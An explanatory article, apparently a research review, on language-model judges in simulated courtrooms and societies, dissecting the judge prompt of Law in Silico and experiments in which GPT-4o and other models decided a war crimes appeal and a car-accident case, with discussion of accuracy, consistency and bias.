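# Language-model judges in simulated lawsuits: how case context and reasoning steps affect verdicts

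## Language models as judges: terms and settings

A language-model judge is a program, of the kind behind ChatGPT, that receives the file of a dispute and returns a verdict. Researchers place such judges in simulated courtrooms and simulated societies, where other language models often play the parties and their lawyers. At little cost, researchers can rerun a simulated trial with one fact changed, which no real court can do, and they don't need professional judges, who rarely agree to take part in experiments. How much researchers can learn from the verdicts about law or about the models depends on where the cases come from and what counts as the right answer, and published experiments differ widely on both.

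### Models, prompts and agents

Developers train a language model on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given an input text, called the prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. A judge agent is a language model prompted to decide a dispute between parties in a simulation. Its prompt has two main parts. The role instruction defines the model's role and how it must apply the law. The case context describes the parties, the complaint, the facts and the applicable law.

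In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide an appeal in a war crimes case. In the role instruction, they told the model that it was an appeals judge at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and had to affirm or reverse the decision below. The case context held the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the statute, a precedent and the trial judgment. The trial judgments averaged about 229,000 tokens and GPT-4o could take in only 128,000, so the model first summarised the judgment and the precedent and then decided from its own summaries. Apart from what it learned in training, a judge agent has only the prompt to go on, so it cannot consider details left out of the summaries.

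Sampling temperature sets how much chance affects the model's choice of each token. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs mostly agree. At higher values, it picks less likely tokens more often. OpenAI's scale for GPT-4o runs from 0 to 2. Posner and Saran used 0.7, ran each of four versions of the appeal 25 times, and found no significant difference when they repeated the work at 0.3 and at 1. Because the 25 runs of each version differ only in their chance draws, they resemble asking one person the same question 25 times rather than asking 25 judges. More runs measure that one model more precisely but don't show how another model would rule.

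An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it do more than answer once. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists planning, memory and tool use as the main additions. The judge in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has all three. It opens the hearing, identifies the disputed issues and questions the parties. A memory module carries summaries from one stage to the next, and a search tool fetches provisions from a library of more than 17,000. GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal had none of these additions and gave its ruling in a single response, but the term "judge agent" covers it too.

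### From rule-based programs to judge agents

Early legal simulations relied on rule-based knowledge systems, according to the short history in Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Law in Silico*. In such a system, a programmer writes the law as explicit conditions and the program applies them. Its output is predictable, but someone must first translate both the statute and the messy facts into terms the program accepts. Later researchers replaced the hand-written rules with statistical models trained on court texts. These models predicted outcomes without simulating the arguments or the trial, with published successes on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, China and India.

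Language models accept facts and law in ordinary prose, so neither has to be translated first. In 2023 researchers built Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language-model agents that remember, plan and talk to one another. Simulated courtrooms soon followed. AgentCourt (2024) has a judge agent that oversees the proceedings, identifies the points in dispute and delivers the judgment. AgentsCourt (2024) combined a simulated debate with retrieved legal knowledge. SimCourt (2025) reproduced the stages of a Chinese criminal trial, and Law in Silico placed adjudication inside a simulated society with its own legislature.

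Liu and colleagues survey a field that includes legal research, compliance work, contract drafting and, as one small branch, courtroom simulation. Two of their criticisms apply directly to judge agents. First, most of the datasets come from the Chinese legal system, so conclusions may not hold elsewhere. Second, researchers have not sufficiently validated the role-played judges and lawyers. It remains unclear how closely the agents' behaviour follows real practice, or how much it changes with the wording of the prompt. A simulation can produce a transcript that resembles a trial even if the verdict does not depend on the evidence and arguments.

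### Deciding disputes and grading answers

Computer scientists use the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) for a model that grades the output of other models, as a cheap substitute for human evaluators. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) traces the method to work by Zheng and colleagues in 2023. *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces a typical grader prompt, which contains a user's question and answers from two AI assistants. The grader must choose the better answer, considering qualities such as helpfulness, depth, creativity and level of detail, and finish with A, B, or C for a tie. The prompt does not mention a legal claim, a burden of proof or a law.

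The same model can serve as both courtroom judge and grader in one study. Chen and colleagues use the Chinese model Kimi-K2.5 as the judge agent that hears a civil case and writes the judgment. Kimi-K2.5 also grades this judgment against the real one on five dimensions, with the most weight on the conclusion (35%) and the sums of money (25%). Graders are known to favour their own output, so this arrangement may bias the scores. Any such bias did not put Kimi first, however, as simulations with the rival model GLM as judge scored higher than those with Kimi (5.31 against 5.19).

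Most of the large reliability studies concern graders, so their results are at best indirect evidence about judge agents. A grader compares the quality of two texts, whereas a court decides whether a claim succeeds under the law, and a clumsily argued claim may still be a good one. The standard of evaluation also differs. In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal exam answers, Nagl (2026) notes that computer scientists validate an automatic grader by its agreement with human grades, while examination law requires a stated standard, applied with reasons. Nagl does not claim that findings about exams transfer to other tasks, even closely related ones such as draft judgments.

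Judging a lawsuit also differs from grading two answers to the same question because the parties have different roles. The plaintiff must prove the case, and the defendant may have to pay. The two answers are interchangeable, so a researcher can swap them and expect the same winner. A grader's preference for whichever answer comes first is therefore a good reason to test whether the order of the briefs affects a judge agent, but the effect may not carry over.

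In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded several models' written tests from the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears public procurement disputes. Its scores ranged only from 85 to 90, while human examiners put 29 points between GPT-4.1 and the weakest candidate, a model called Bielik. The examiners also found many legal and logical weaknesses that GPT-4o largely overlooked. In the war crimes appeal, however, GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than human judges did, so a model can evidently grade poorly and still follow precedent closely.

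### Three settings for the evidence

In a simulated society, lawsuits arise from the agents' conduct. Researchers write the rules and describe the agents, then let them work, bargain or cheat over several rounds. When one agent complains about another, the dispute goes to a judge agent, and the correct verdict is the one the simulation's rules require. Where the judge follows the principle of no penalty without a law, as in Law in Silico, it must reject a complaint about conduct that no rule forbids, however harmful the conduct was. The main advantage of this setting is that both parties, such as a losing employer and a winning worker, continue into the next round, so researchers can observe the ruling's effects.

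A simulated society cannot establish how a real court would rule, because no real court has its legal code or its cases. It is also poorly suited to comparing judges, because each run can produce different disputes, so two judge agents may never hear the same set of cases. And since language models supply the conduct and the facts as well as the verdict, a misconception they share can go unnoticed throughout the simulation.

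Courtroom simulations start from real case files and use the real court's decision as the standard for scoring. Chen and colleagues supplied the complaint, the defence, the facts and the evidence from 100 Chinese civil cases and withheld the real judgment until scoring. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents SimCourt, counts a prison term as correct if it falls within the same statutory range as the actual sentence. The cases have the complexity of real life, but a judge agent that repeats a court's mistake is scored as accurate.

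The case file may also reveal the verdict. A court usually settles the facts only when it reaches judgment, as *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) points out, so a model that receives those facts has information that no judge has at the start of a trial. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) describes many early papers that claimed to predict verdicts but used judgment texts that still contained them.

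Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured the subtler version of the problem in summaries of UK Employment Tribunal decisions that were supposed to omit the outcome. In 289 of 1,128 test claims (25.6%), at least one of two expert annotators found wording that hinted at the result. The researchers also trained simple statistical classifiers, not judge agents, on three-word phrases from the summaries. A classifier using 5,000 phrases scored 62.3 out of 100 on a measure that weights each type of outcome equally. One using only the 200 phrases that a language model had flagged as revealing, such as "claimant failed to", scored 56.1. Law PhD students who saw the same summaries scored about 51.

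Retraining without the 200 phrases barely lowered the score, to 61.6. Watson and colleagues conclude that real signal remains after the hints are removed. That is plausible, but the list of phrases was rough. On a sample of 30, the language model's labels matched a law professor's only 53% of the time, so other hints were probably missed.

The same doubt applies to the civil court simulation. When Chen and colleagues took the court-established facts away from their judge agent, its average score on 30 cases fell by about a tenth, from 5.47 to 4.95. The agent may have scored higher with the facts because they were reliable or because they hinted at the outcome, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Published cases pose two other problems. A model may recall the decision from its training data, and the cases are unrepresentative because most disputes settle or end without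 a published opinion.

Controlled experiments avoid these difficulties by inventing a case or altering a real one, then varying chosen features while keeping the rest of the file fixed. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reused a car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. The judge had to decide whether Kansas law, which capped damages for pain and suffering, or Nebraska law, which did not, governed the award. A judge in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a judge in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the experiment took to be the parties' shared home state. The experiment varied the court, the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions, each with a legally required result. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached that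 result in all 200 runs, while the human judges reached it in 52% of their decisions.

When researchers fix the answer in advance and hold every other word constant, a shift in verdicts suggests that the feature they changed caused it. However, a language model may fill in unstated background differently when one detail changes, so that more varies than the researcher intended. Posner and Saran checked for this by telling the model that it was part of an experiment and asking it to consider sympathy directly, and the results were identical. A single invented accident is still weak evidence about ordinary litigation, and the simulation includes no live hearing.

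The required result is also sometimes open to dispute. Posner and Saran themselves doubt that South Dakota's test permits only one answer. If the test leaves room for judgment, some of the human "errors" were lawful uses of discretion, and the real gap between the judges and GPT-5 is smaller than the difference in their percentages.

### Accuracy, consistency and bias

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with a stated standard, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing that standard. Consistency is how often a case gets the same verdict when it is rerun or reworded without changing its meaning. Bias is a systematic shift in verdicts caused by a feature that should not matter in law.

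An invented example shows how the three differ. Suppose a legal code requires landlords to return a tenant's deposit unless they prove damage. A landlord has kept the deposit without proving damage, so the tenant should win. Two versions of the case file are identical except that one describes the tenant as a nurse and the other as unemployed. Four judge agents decide each version 20 times. Consistency is the share of runs that match the most common verdict on that version, and bias is the difference between the tenant's win rates in the two versions.

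| Judge agent | Wins for the nurse | Wins for the tenant out of work | Accuracy | Consistency | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% | none |
| B | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 50% | 100% | 100 points |
| C | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 100% | none |
| D | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 50% | none |

Judge B gives the same verdict every time a file is rerun, but it is as biased as possible. Judge C is just as consistent and treats both tenants alike, but its verdicts are always wrong. Judges B and D have the same accuracy for different reasons. A researcher who reran only the nurse's file would find no fault in B.

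Accuracy can also overstate how well a judge agent performs. If tenants should win 80% of the cases on a docket, an agent that always rules for the tenant, without considering the file, is 80% accurate. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this. It is (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. For the agent that always rules for the tenant, p and e are both 0.8, so kappa is zero.

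Real models show the same patterns. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders over about 541,000 judgments. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs (above 0.95, where 1 is perfect) but still strongly favoured answers in one position. Qwen's choices split roughly 69 to 31 between the positions, whereas an unbiased grader's would split near 50 to 50. Norman and colleagues note that a grader that always picked answer A would get a perfect score for repeatability.

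In the car accident case, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, reached the required result every time in South Dakota and never in Wyoming, because it applied the law of the parties' home state whichever court it was supposed to be sitting in. Its overall rate of 50% could therefore be mistaken for guessing.

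## The judge in a simulated company town

Wang and colleagues published the prompts used in Law in Silico, including the template for its judge agent. Readers can use them to follow a lawsuit from complaint to payment and check what information the judge had at each point.

Law in Silico has two parts, and only one has a judge. In the large-scale part, each of 10,000 agents faces a single temptation, such as a handbag in a boutique window, and picks one of three responses. The researchers then compare the resulting crime rates with official statistics. For one developed country, Qwen2.5-72B produced a theft rate of 1.16%, compared with a real rate of 1.35%, while LLaMA3.3-70B produced an assault rate of about 12%, compared with a real rate of 0.26%. These rates reflect agents' decisions to break the law, involve no verdicts, and come from different models than the one that plays the judge,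 so even a perfect match would not show that the judge decides well.

### The town and its law

The judge works in the small-scale part, a remote town where one company employs all the residents. The town has no other employers and almost no workers from elsewhere, so workers have trouble leaving the company and it has trouble replacing them. Three labourers deal with the company from January to April. Every agent acts twice a month, for a total of eight two-week turns.

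At the start, the company has 100,000 in capital, and each labourer has 2,000 in cash and living costs of 1,500 a month. The wage is 30 an hour for a 40-hour week, so a full-time labourer earns 4,800 in a four-week month. The company spends 500 a month on safety. The program randomly assigns each labourer an age, a sex, a job such as welder or forklift driver, and a temperament such as patient, risk-averse or short-tempered.

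The company pursues profit. The labourers pursue a high score on a welfare index, a weighted sum of four terms:

W = 0.15 × safety + 0.283 × (wage + hours + cash)

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The wage term reaches 1 at 60 an hour, the safety term at 600 a month and the cash term at 18,000, while the hours term falls from 1 at 20 hours to 0 at 168. The starting conditions give about 54 points out of 100. A wage cut from 30 to 29.5 directly lowers a labourer's score by only a quarter of a point, so on the index alone a labourer has little reason to sue over it.

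Labourers can work, negotiate, strike, sabotage equipment or sue, and the company can sue them. Both sides may break the law if they think the reward is worth the risk. Their prompts include a background story about a town with no laws and no court. As printed, the story is the same even in runs where the prompt later lists current laws. The judge's template does not include the story.

DeepSeek-Chat plays the company and the labourers and also runs the legal system. Wang and colleagues set its temperature to 1.0 to encourage varied strategies. That suits the labourers, who should differ from one another, but it is an odd choice for a judge who must apply rules mechanically, because chance can change the ruling on identical facts.

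Some runs begin without any law. Others begin with a starting code of three articles, all of which bind the company:

| Article | Rule | Compensation | Penalty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | At least 30 an hour | The wage shortfall | 200% of "the total wages owed" | Per violation |
| Overtime | At least 150% of the standard hourly wage for hours beyond 40 a week | Unpaid overtime wages, at the 150% rate | 100% of unpaid overtime wages | Per violation |
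| Safety | At least 500 a month | None | The gap between actual spending and 500 | Per action turn |

### From complaint to payment

Suppose that the company, under the starting code, cuts one labourer's wage to 29.5 for a single turn, just below the legal minimum of 30. Wang and colleagues give this figure from runs in which they noticed companies testing labourers with small infringements and returning to the legal wage once sued. Those runs used a fuller code of four articles, but the minimum wage was the same.

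The company moves first in each turn. The labourer then reads the company's latest action, the current working conditions and the law, writes private reasoning, and describes one action in a single sentence. To sue, the labourer gives the reason in that sentence, for example that the company paid 29.5 an hour when the law requires 30. That sentence becomes the complaint, with no lawyer to draft it and no evidence attached.

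Another language-model agent, the Game Master, determines the result of each action. It is named after the person who describes the results of players' moves in tabletop role-playing games. Its output is in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that a program can read. It describes the result in one sentence and rates the effects on the economy and on welfare with phrases such as "Minor Loss" instead of numbers. It also rates the legal risk and names the law that the action might violate, which amounts to a kind of preliminary legal opinion, whether or not anyone sues.

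The Game Master also decides who worked that turn. Strikers and saboteurs count as absent, as does an agent who contradicts itself by claiming to have worked a full shift and blocked the factory gates all day. Labourers who file a lawsuit normally count as working, since they can file outside production time. In one experiment, the researchers counted litigation as absence too and charged 200 to file. The labourer in the example would then pay five times the 40 at stake and also lose wages.

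The judge receives the case in one prompt and rules in one response, without holding a hearing or questioning either party. If it finds the defendant guilty, it sets the compensation owed to the plaintiff and the penalty owed to the state. Wang and colleagues also describe a separate enforcement module that determines penalties, but they print no prompt for it, and the judge's output already contains both amounts.

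Each month, a legislator agent reads a summary of the lawsuits. It counts the guilty verdicts under each article and looks for penalties too small to deter and acquittals that suggest a loophole. It can then amend the code or add to it, so a ruling can affect people who had no part in the case.

### The role instruction

Wang and colleagues cast the model as a "computational judge" that works as a "strict logical processor". They then give it four principles.

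Under the first, the judge may use only the current law codes and the case context, not real-world law, personal ethics or common sense. A model trained on real legal texts could otherwise apply what it learned about unfair dismissal and collective bargaining, and the experiment would no longer measure the effects of the town's own law.

The ban can discourage the judge from relying on outside rules, but it cannot remove what the model learned in training. The judge needs some of that knowledge to understand what overtime is, or that a wage cut applies to future hours and not past ones. GPT-4.1 failed to apply Wyoming's rule in the car accident case, and telling DeepSeek-Chat to follow only the stated law does not show that it does.

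The second principle is that there is no crime and no penalty without a law (the prompt also includes the Latin, *nullum crimen sine lege* and *nulla poena sine lege*). The judge must return "not guilty" unless the defendant's actions explicitly violate an article, so every early lawsuit must fail in runs that begin without any law.

In real legal systems, this principle belongs to criminal law, where it protects people from punishment under rules that did not exist when they acted. Wang and colleagues extend it to compensation between an employer and a worker. Suppose the company promises a labourer 35 an hour and pays 31. In most real courts, the labourer could sue for breach of contract. In the town, 31 is above the minimum of 30 and no article covers broken promises, so the company is not guilty.

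Gaps in the code therefore favour the defendant. Under the original code, the defendant is usually the company, since labourers filed about three times as many suits. The code also imposes no duties on labourers, so the company should lose any suit against a striker or saboteur until the legislator adds one. These suits would be a simple test of the judge, because any guilty verdict against a labourer under the original code is a mistake. Wang and colleagues count the suits each side filed in this setting but do not report the verdicts.

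The third principle requires the judge to cite the violated article whenever it finds a defendant guilty. This makes convictions easier to check because a researcher can compare the cited article with the facts. Acquittals are harder to check because the judge could return "not guilty" without a citation whether it overlooked the wage article or considered it and found no violation.

Under the fourth, the judge must calculate all sums directly from the figures or formulas in the code. If an article provides no formula for compensation, the judge must award none. The safety article has no such formula, so a labourer who works in unsafe conditions receives nothing under it, even if the company pays a penalty.

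The template also has empty slots for extra instructions. Wang and colleagues fill them only in their experiments with corrupt or partisan courts.

### The case context

The case context names the plaintiff and the defendant, quotes the plaintiff's reason for suing and sets out the current law. It then has a slot for the facts and a sentence about average working conditions in the town. Wang and colleagues did not test how any of these fields affects the verdict, so the effects suggested below are based only on an analysis of the wording.

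The most obvious omission from the judge's template is a slot for the company's defence. The company learns of the lawsuit because its prompt lists any summons alongside the current laws. In the wage example, the company might have paid the missing 40 a few days later, which would settle the claim for compensation, or the labourer might have been on strike for one of the two weeks, which would halve it. The judge can consider either fact only if it appears in the slot for the facts.

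The plaintiff's sentence is also the only argument that the judge reads. It may steer the judge towards facts that support the claim, which would favour whichever side sues. A labourer accused of sabotage would be at the same disadvantage as the company in the wage case. But the code recognises no excuses, so many defences could not change the correct verdict. A company that pleaded hardship or an honest mistake would still have paid less than 30. The rule that unclear cases end in acquittal favours the defendant. It would take an experiment to tell which effect is larger.

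The template shows only a placeholder for the facts. The legislator's prompt suggests what fills it, because it lists the data the judge can obtain: the company's profit and, from the labourer's contract, the hourly wage, weekly hours, safety spending and overtime terms. Profit is irrelevant to whether the company paid the minimum wage, but a judge given a high profit figure may be more likely to rule against the company.

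If the slot also includes the Game Master's records, the judge sees a rating such as "High Risk" and the name of an article before it starts its own analysis. It could simply adopt that assessment. The two assessments would then agree without independently supporting each other, especially as the same model may have produced both.

The sentence on working conditions gives the average wage as 30 an hour, average safety spending as 500 a month and the average week as 40 hours. These averages are not law, but they appear under the heading "Case Context", so the first principle allows the judge to use them.

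Under the starting code, the three averages equal the three legal thresholds, so a judge that mistook the average wage for the minimum wage would still decide correctly, and its error would go unnoticed. In a run without a wage law, a labourer paid 25 an hour must lose, but a judge making the same mistake would find that the company had underpaid. If the legislator later raised the minimum to 32, relying on the average could lead the judge to rule wrongly for the company.

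The averages also go out of date as soon as conditions change. The program fills them in from the simulation's starting values, so if the company, the town's only employer, cut everyone's pay to 25, the real average would fall to 25 but the judge would still read that it was 30.

There may be a good reason to include these figures. The overtime article doesn't define the "standard hourly wage", which could mean the town's average or the worker's own wage. For a labourer earning 32 an hour, the overtime rate is 45 if it is based on the town's average and 48 if it is based on the labourer's own wage.

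### Four steps and seven output fields

The judge must reason in four steps. First, it summarises the defendant's actions that are relevant to the lawsuit. Second, it identifies and quotes the articles that govern those actions. Third, it compares the actions with the articles, states whether an explicit violation occurred and gives the verdict. Only if the verdict is guilty is there a fourth step, which covers compensation and the penalty and shows the calculations.

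The first step covers only the defendant's conduct that is relevant to the plaintiff's claim, so the wording of the complaint can narrow the case. Suppose a labourer sues over safety spending, but the facts also show unpaid overtime. The judge has no clear instruction to raise the second violation itself, so the labourer might lose a case they would have won by suing over the overtime.

The fourth step also conflicts with the fourth principle. In the steps, Wang and colleagues define compensation as the difference between what the law required the company to pay and what it paid. Under the principle, the judge awards nothing if the article has no compensation formula. The conflict does not arise under the starting code, because both of its articles on pay provide for compensation, but the legislator may leave compensation out of a new article. If a new article set a minimum wage of 32 without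 providing for compensation, a labourer paid 30 would receive the difference under the step and nothing under the principle.

The judge returns its decision as a JSON record with seven fields in this order:

1. reasoning steps
2. verdict
3. justification
4. applicable law
5. calculation steps
6. penalty
7. compensation

The order of the fields matters because what the judge writes in the first can influence the verdict in the second. The justification comes after the verdict, so it cannot have influenced the verdict, although the prompt describes it as a summary of the judge's reasoning. The applicable law also comes after the verdict, so unless the judge already identified an article in its reasoning and only has to repeat it, it must find one to fit the verdict it has given.

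The model writes the calculation before the two sums, so it can work them out first. But it writes the verdict before the calculation, even though the verdict in a wage case depends on the same arithmetic. A judge that wrote "guilty" and then found no shortfall would have to contradict itself or award zero.

The first field could contain a full analysis in one run and a single line in another, because Wang and colleagues instruct the judge to follow the four steps "internally" but also ask for the steps in the output. The company and the labourers have a separate section for their thinking and are told to do any calculations there. The judge has no such section and may not write any text outside the JSON record. If it leaves the reasoning field nearly empty, it writes almost no reasoning before its verdict, and the four steps may have had little effect.

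The format causes two smaller problems. The last field holds one amount "for each plaintiff", so it can't record different amounts for labourers who sue together but worked different hours. The printed template lacks a comma after the calculation field, so a judge that copied it exactly would return a record that many programs could not read, though models often correct such errors.

### A wage half a unit too low

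In the wage example, the labourer worked 80 hours at 29.5 instead of 30. The compensation is simple:

(30 − 29.5) × 80 = 40

The penalty is 200% of "the total wages owed", a phrase with two plausible meanings. If it means the wages still unpaid, the total is the shortfall of 40 and the penalty is 80. If it means all the wages due for the turn, the total is 30 × 80 = 2,400 and the penalty is 4,800, which is as much as the labourer earns in a month.

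In everyday English, a debt that has been paid is no longer owed, which supports 80. But the same article uses the words "wage shortfall" in its line on compensation. A lawyer could argue for 4,800 on the grounds that the drafter would have repeated those words if the penalty had been meant to depend on the shortfall.

Many real courts interpret an unclear penalty in favour of the defendant, which would again give 80. The judge in the town isn't allowed to use that convention, because the first principle excludes real-world legal knowledge, and the town's code has no rule of interpretation to replace it. The judge must therefore choose a meaning before it can follow the instruction to calculate mechanically.

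The choice of reading makes a large difference to a company that cares only about profit. The company saves 40 by underpaying, but if the labourer sues and wins, it repays the 40 plus a penalty P. Underpayment therefore breaks even when the chance of losing a lawsuit is 40 / (40 + P). Under the first reading, the penalty is 80 and the break-even chance is one in three, so the company can profit from underpaying labourers who seldom sue. Under the second, the penalty is 4,800 and the break-even chance is one in 121, so the company would need to be almost certain of not losing a lawsuit. At a temperature of 1.0, the judge might adopt different readings in different cases.

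The compensation is also less certain than it appears, because the judge needs to use a turn length of two weeks to calculate 80 hours. The legislator's prompt includes this length, but the judge's template includes only the fact that each month has a fixed number of turns. Unless the slot for the facts supplies the length of a turn or the total hours, the judge has to assume a length. It would award compensation of 20 if it assumed one week and 80 if it assumed a month.

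The safety article is harder to apply, because it sets a monthly minimum of 500 but charges the penalty per turn. If the company spends 300 on safety in a month, it falls 200 short, and the penalty equals that shortfall. The judge must apply the full penalty in every turn in which a violation occurred, and it may not convert between turns and months, so a month with two turns brings a fine of 400. If the judge instead compared the 150 spent in each turn with the monthly minimum, it would find a shortfall of 350 twice and impose a fine of 700.

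It is also unclear whether the minimum of 500 applies to the whole company or to each employee. The article refers to the company's spending, while the labourers' prompt lists safety spending per employee. With three labourers, the company's legal minimum could be 500 or 1,500.

### What remains untested

In the October 2025 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues vary the law, the cost of suing, the labourers' trust in the courts and the court's loyalties. They do not report removing any of the four reasoning steps or any field of the case context to see whether the verdicts change, and they do not report the judge's accuracy. Their results on welfare and litigation come from a town with this judge, so those results cannot show how much the four steps contributed.

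Such an ablation would take little work. Under the starting code, the two sides together filed about seven lawsuits per run, or roughly 44 over six runs. A researcher could save these cases, settle the unclear phrases in the code, and work out the correct verdicts and sums by hand. The judge could then decide the same cases without the four steps, without the town's averages, or with a statement from the defendant.

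The version that Wang and colleagues published in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026 adds a stage called "Micro-to-Macro", in which the researchers let laws develop through conflicts in small simulations and then apply them to large populations of agents. The abstract mentions no ablation of the judge, though the full paper may include one. The new stage could spread the judge's errors further. If the judge read the wage penalty as 80 and the legislator concluded that fines were too low to deter, the resulting amendment could become law for the whole population.

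## How facts, precedent and party characteristics affect the verdict

The company town's judge has not been tested, but researchers have used controlled experiments to measure how single features of a case file, such as the precedent or the defendant's wealth, affect other models' verdicts. In two of these experiments, on an international appeal and an American car accident, how likeable the parties were did not affect most models' decisions. In a much larger experiment on Chinese criminal sentences, dozens of details that should not matter, including the judge's savings, affected the models' decisions.

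### The war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to decide an appeal that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had created for an experiment on 31 US federal judges and later gave to 91 law students. Spamann and Klöhn based the appeal on the tribunal's case against Momčilo Perišić, chief of staff of the Yugoslav army, whose support had helped Bosnian Serb forces attack Muslim civilians. The issue was whether the prosecution must prove that a person accused of aiding war crimes "specifically directed" the help towards those crimes.

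The experiment has a 2 × 2 design, with two versions of the defendant and two of the precedent. Ante Horvat, the sympathetic defendant, regrets the violence and joined a reconciliation commission after the war. Borislav Vuković, the unsympathetic one, mocks the tribunal and shows no remorse. One precedent holds that a conviction does not require specific direction, which favours affirming the conviction, and the other holds that it does, which favours reversing it. Both are real rulings of the tribunal's appeals chamber. Neither binds the judges, but precedent is legally relevant to the verdict, whereas a defendant's later remorse normally has no bearing on guilt.

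The table shows how often each group affirmed the conviction. These rates follow from the gaps between groups that Posner and Saran report and from their regression.

| Defendant | Precedent favours | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | affirming | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | affirming | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic | reversing | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | reversing | 72% | 88% | 61% |

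The largest disagreement is in the first row, where the law supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o affirmed every time, while most judges reversed. Overall, the judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to affirm against the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on their decisions. Switching the precedent changed GPT-4o's affirmance rate by 22 points. Switching the defendant changed it by 6 points, which could be due to chance. GPT-4o's rates did not differ significantly from the students'.

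Lawyers call this style formalism, which means deciding by the stated rule or precedent regardless of sympathy for the parties. GPT-4o was only moderately formalist. When the precedent favoured reversing, it still affirmed in 76% of runs. Across all four versions of the case, its rulings matched the precedent 61% of the time, compared with about 66% for the students and 42% for the judges. Posner and Saran suspect that the model generally leans towards affirming because most real appeals fail.

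The judges' figures are also unreliable because only about eight judges saw each version. They affirmed the sympathetic defendant's conviction twice as often when the precedent favoured reversing as when it favoured affirming. Neither respect for precedent nor sympathy explains this difference, so chance probably played a part.

Judges, students and GPT-4o all gave a short written rationale. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its rationales and the statute in 76%, but never mentioned policy, meaning the ruling's effect on future behaviour. The judges, who wrote less, mentioned precedent in 61%, the statute in 34% and policy in 16%, while students mentioned policy in 63%. None of the three groups mentioned sympathy, although the judges' verdicts varied with it.

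Three of the 31 judges voted to reverse but gave reasons for affirming. Posner and Saran looked for similar contradictions in GPT-4o's 100 runs and found none. The judges had only an hour, so haste may explain their mistakes. The check catches only explicit contradictions between verdict and reasons. A judge who reversed out of sympathy and then wrote a sound legal argument for reversing would pass it, so GPT-4o's consistency does not show that its reasons produced its verdicts.

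### Attempts to make GPT-4o decide like a human judge

Posner and Saran next tried prompting GPT-4o to decide as the federal judges had. At first, its affirmance rates differed from the judges' by an average of 21 percentage points across the four versions.

The researchers first asked the model to predict the votes of 25 judges. It predicted 18 votes to affirm in three versions and 17 in the fourth, so neither the precedent nor the defendant made much difference. The average gap grew to 23 points.

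GPT-4o was then told to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, as real judges often do. The gap narrowed to 18 points, but only because the precedent stopped affecting the verdict. Sympathy still had no significant effect. In its rationales, GPT-4o often acknowledged Horvat's reconciliation work but dismissed it as no excuse for the crimes. Two rewordings of the instruction, one asking about remorse, made no significant difference.

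In another attempt, Posner and Saran used Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), in which five fictional judges with conflicting philosophies decide whether trapped cavers who ate a companion are guilty of murder. After reading it, GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would reverse Horvat's conviction despite the precedent, two would affirm and one would abstain. But when told to adopt each judge's philosophy and decide the appeal itself, GPT-4o affirmed every time. One philosophy was legal realism, the view that judges respond to morality, policy and circumstances as well as to legal rules. When it adopted this view, GPT-4o gave policy reasons for following the precedent.

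Only one prompt produced a sympathy effect. It asked GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar and assess whether the trial court had been right. Posner and Saran consider this a step towards the human judges' behaviour, but they describe an effect in the opposite direction. GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, while the judges affirmed more often when he was unsympathetic. The average gap, 22 points, was no smaller than at the start. A final prompt, which asked GPT-4o to imagine being a subject in a social science experiment, again produced a precedent effect and no sympathy effect.

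Posner and Saran suggest that the model learned the official account of judging, in which judges only apply the law. Judicial opinions would reinforce that account, since judges influenced by sympathy don't say so in them. The developer's safety training may also discourage departures from the law. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither explains the legal scholar result.

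Six other models decided the same appeal, each at two temperatures. All except GPT-4.1 decided more like the students than like the judges. Gemini 3 Pro differed from the judges by an average of 58 to 60 points. Always following the precedent would produce a difference of about 58 points, so Gemini 3 Pro seems to have almost always followed it, and it showed no sign of GPT-4o's tendency to affirm.

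Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both temperatures and GPT-4.1 did so at one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic defendant at one. The cues for sympathy were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o also read in full. GPT-4o summarised only the trial judgment and the precedent, and its remarks about Horvat's reconciliation work show that it received these cues. This casts doubt on Posner and Saran's suggestion that the other models could read the whole file and so noticed subtle cues that GPT-4o's summaries had left out.

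GPT-4.1 came closest to the human judges, differing by an average of 7 points at a temperature of 1. At 0.7, however, it was more likely to reverse when the precedent favoured affirming than when it favoured reversing, so a model can resemble experienced judges because it handles the law badly.

### A rule and a standard

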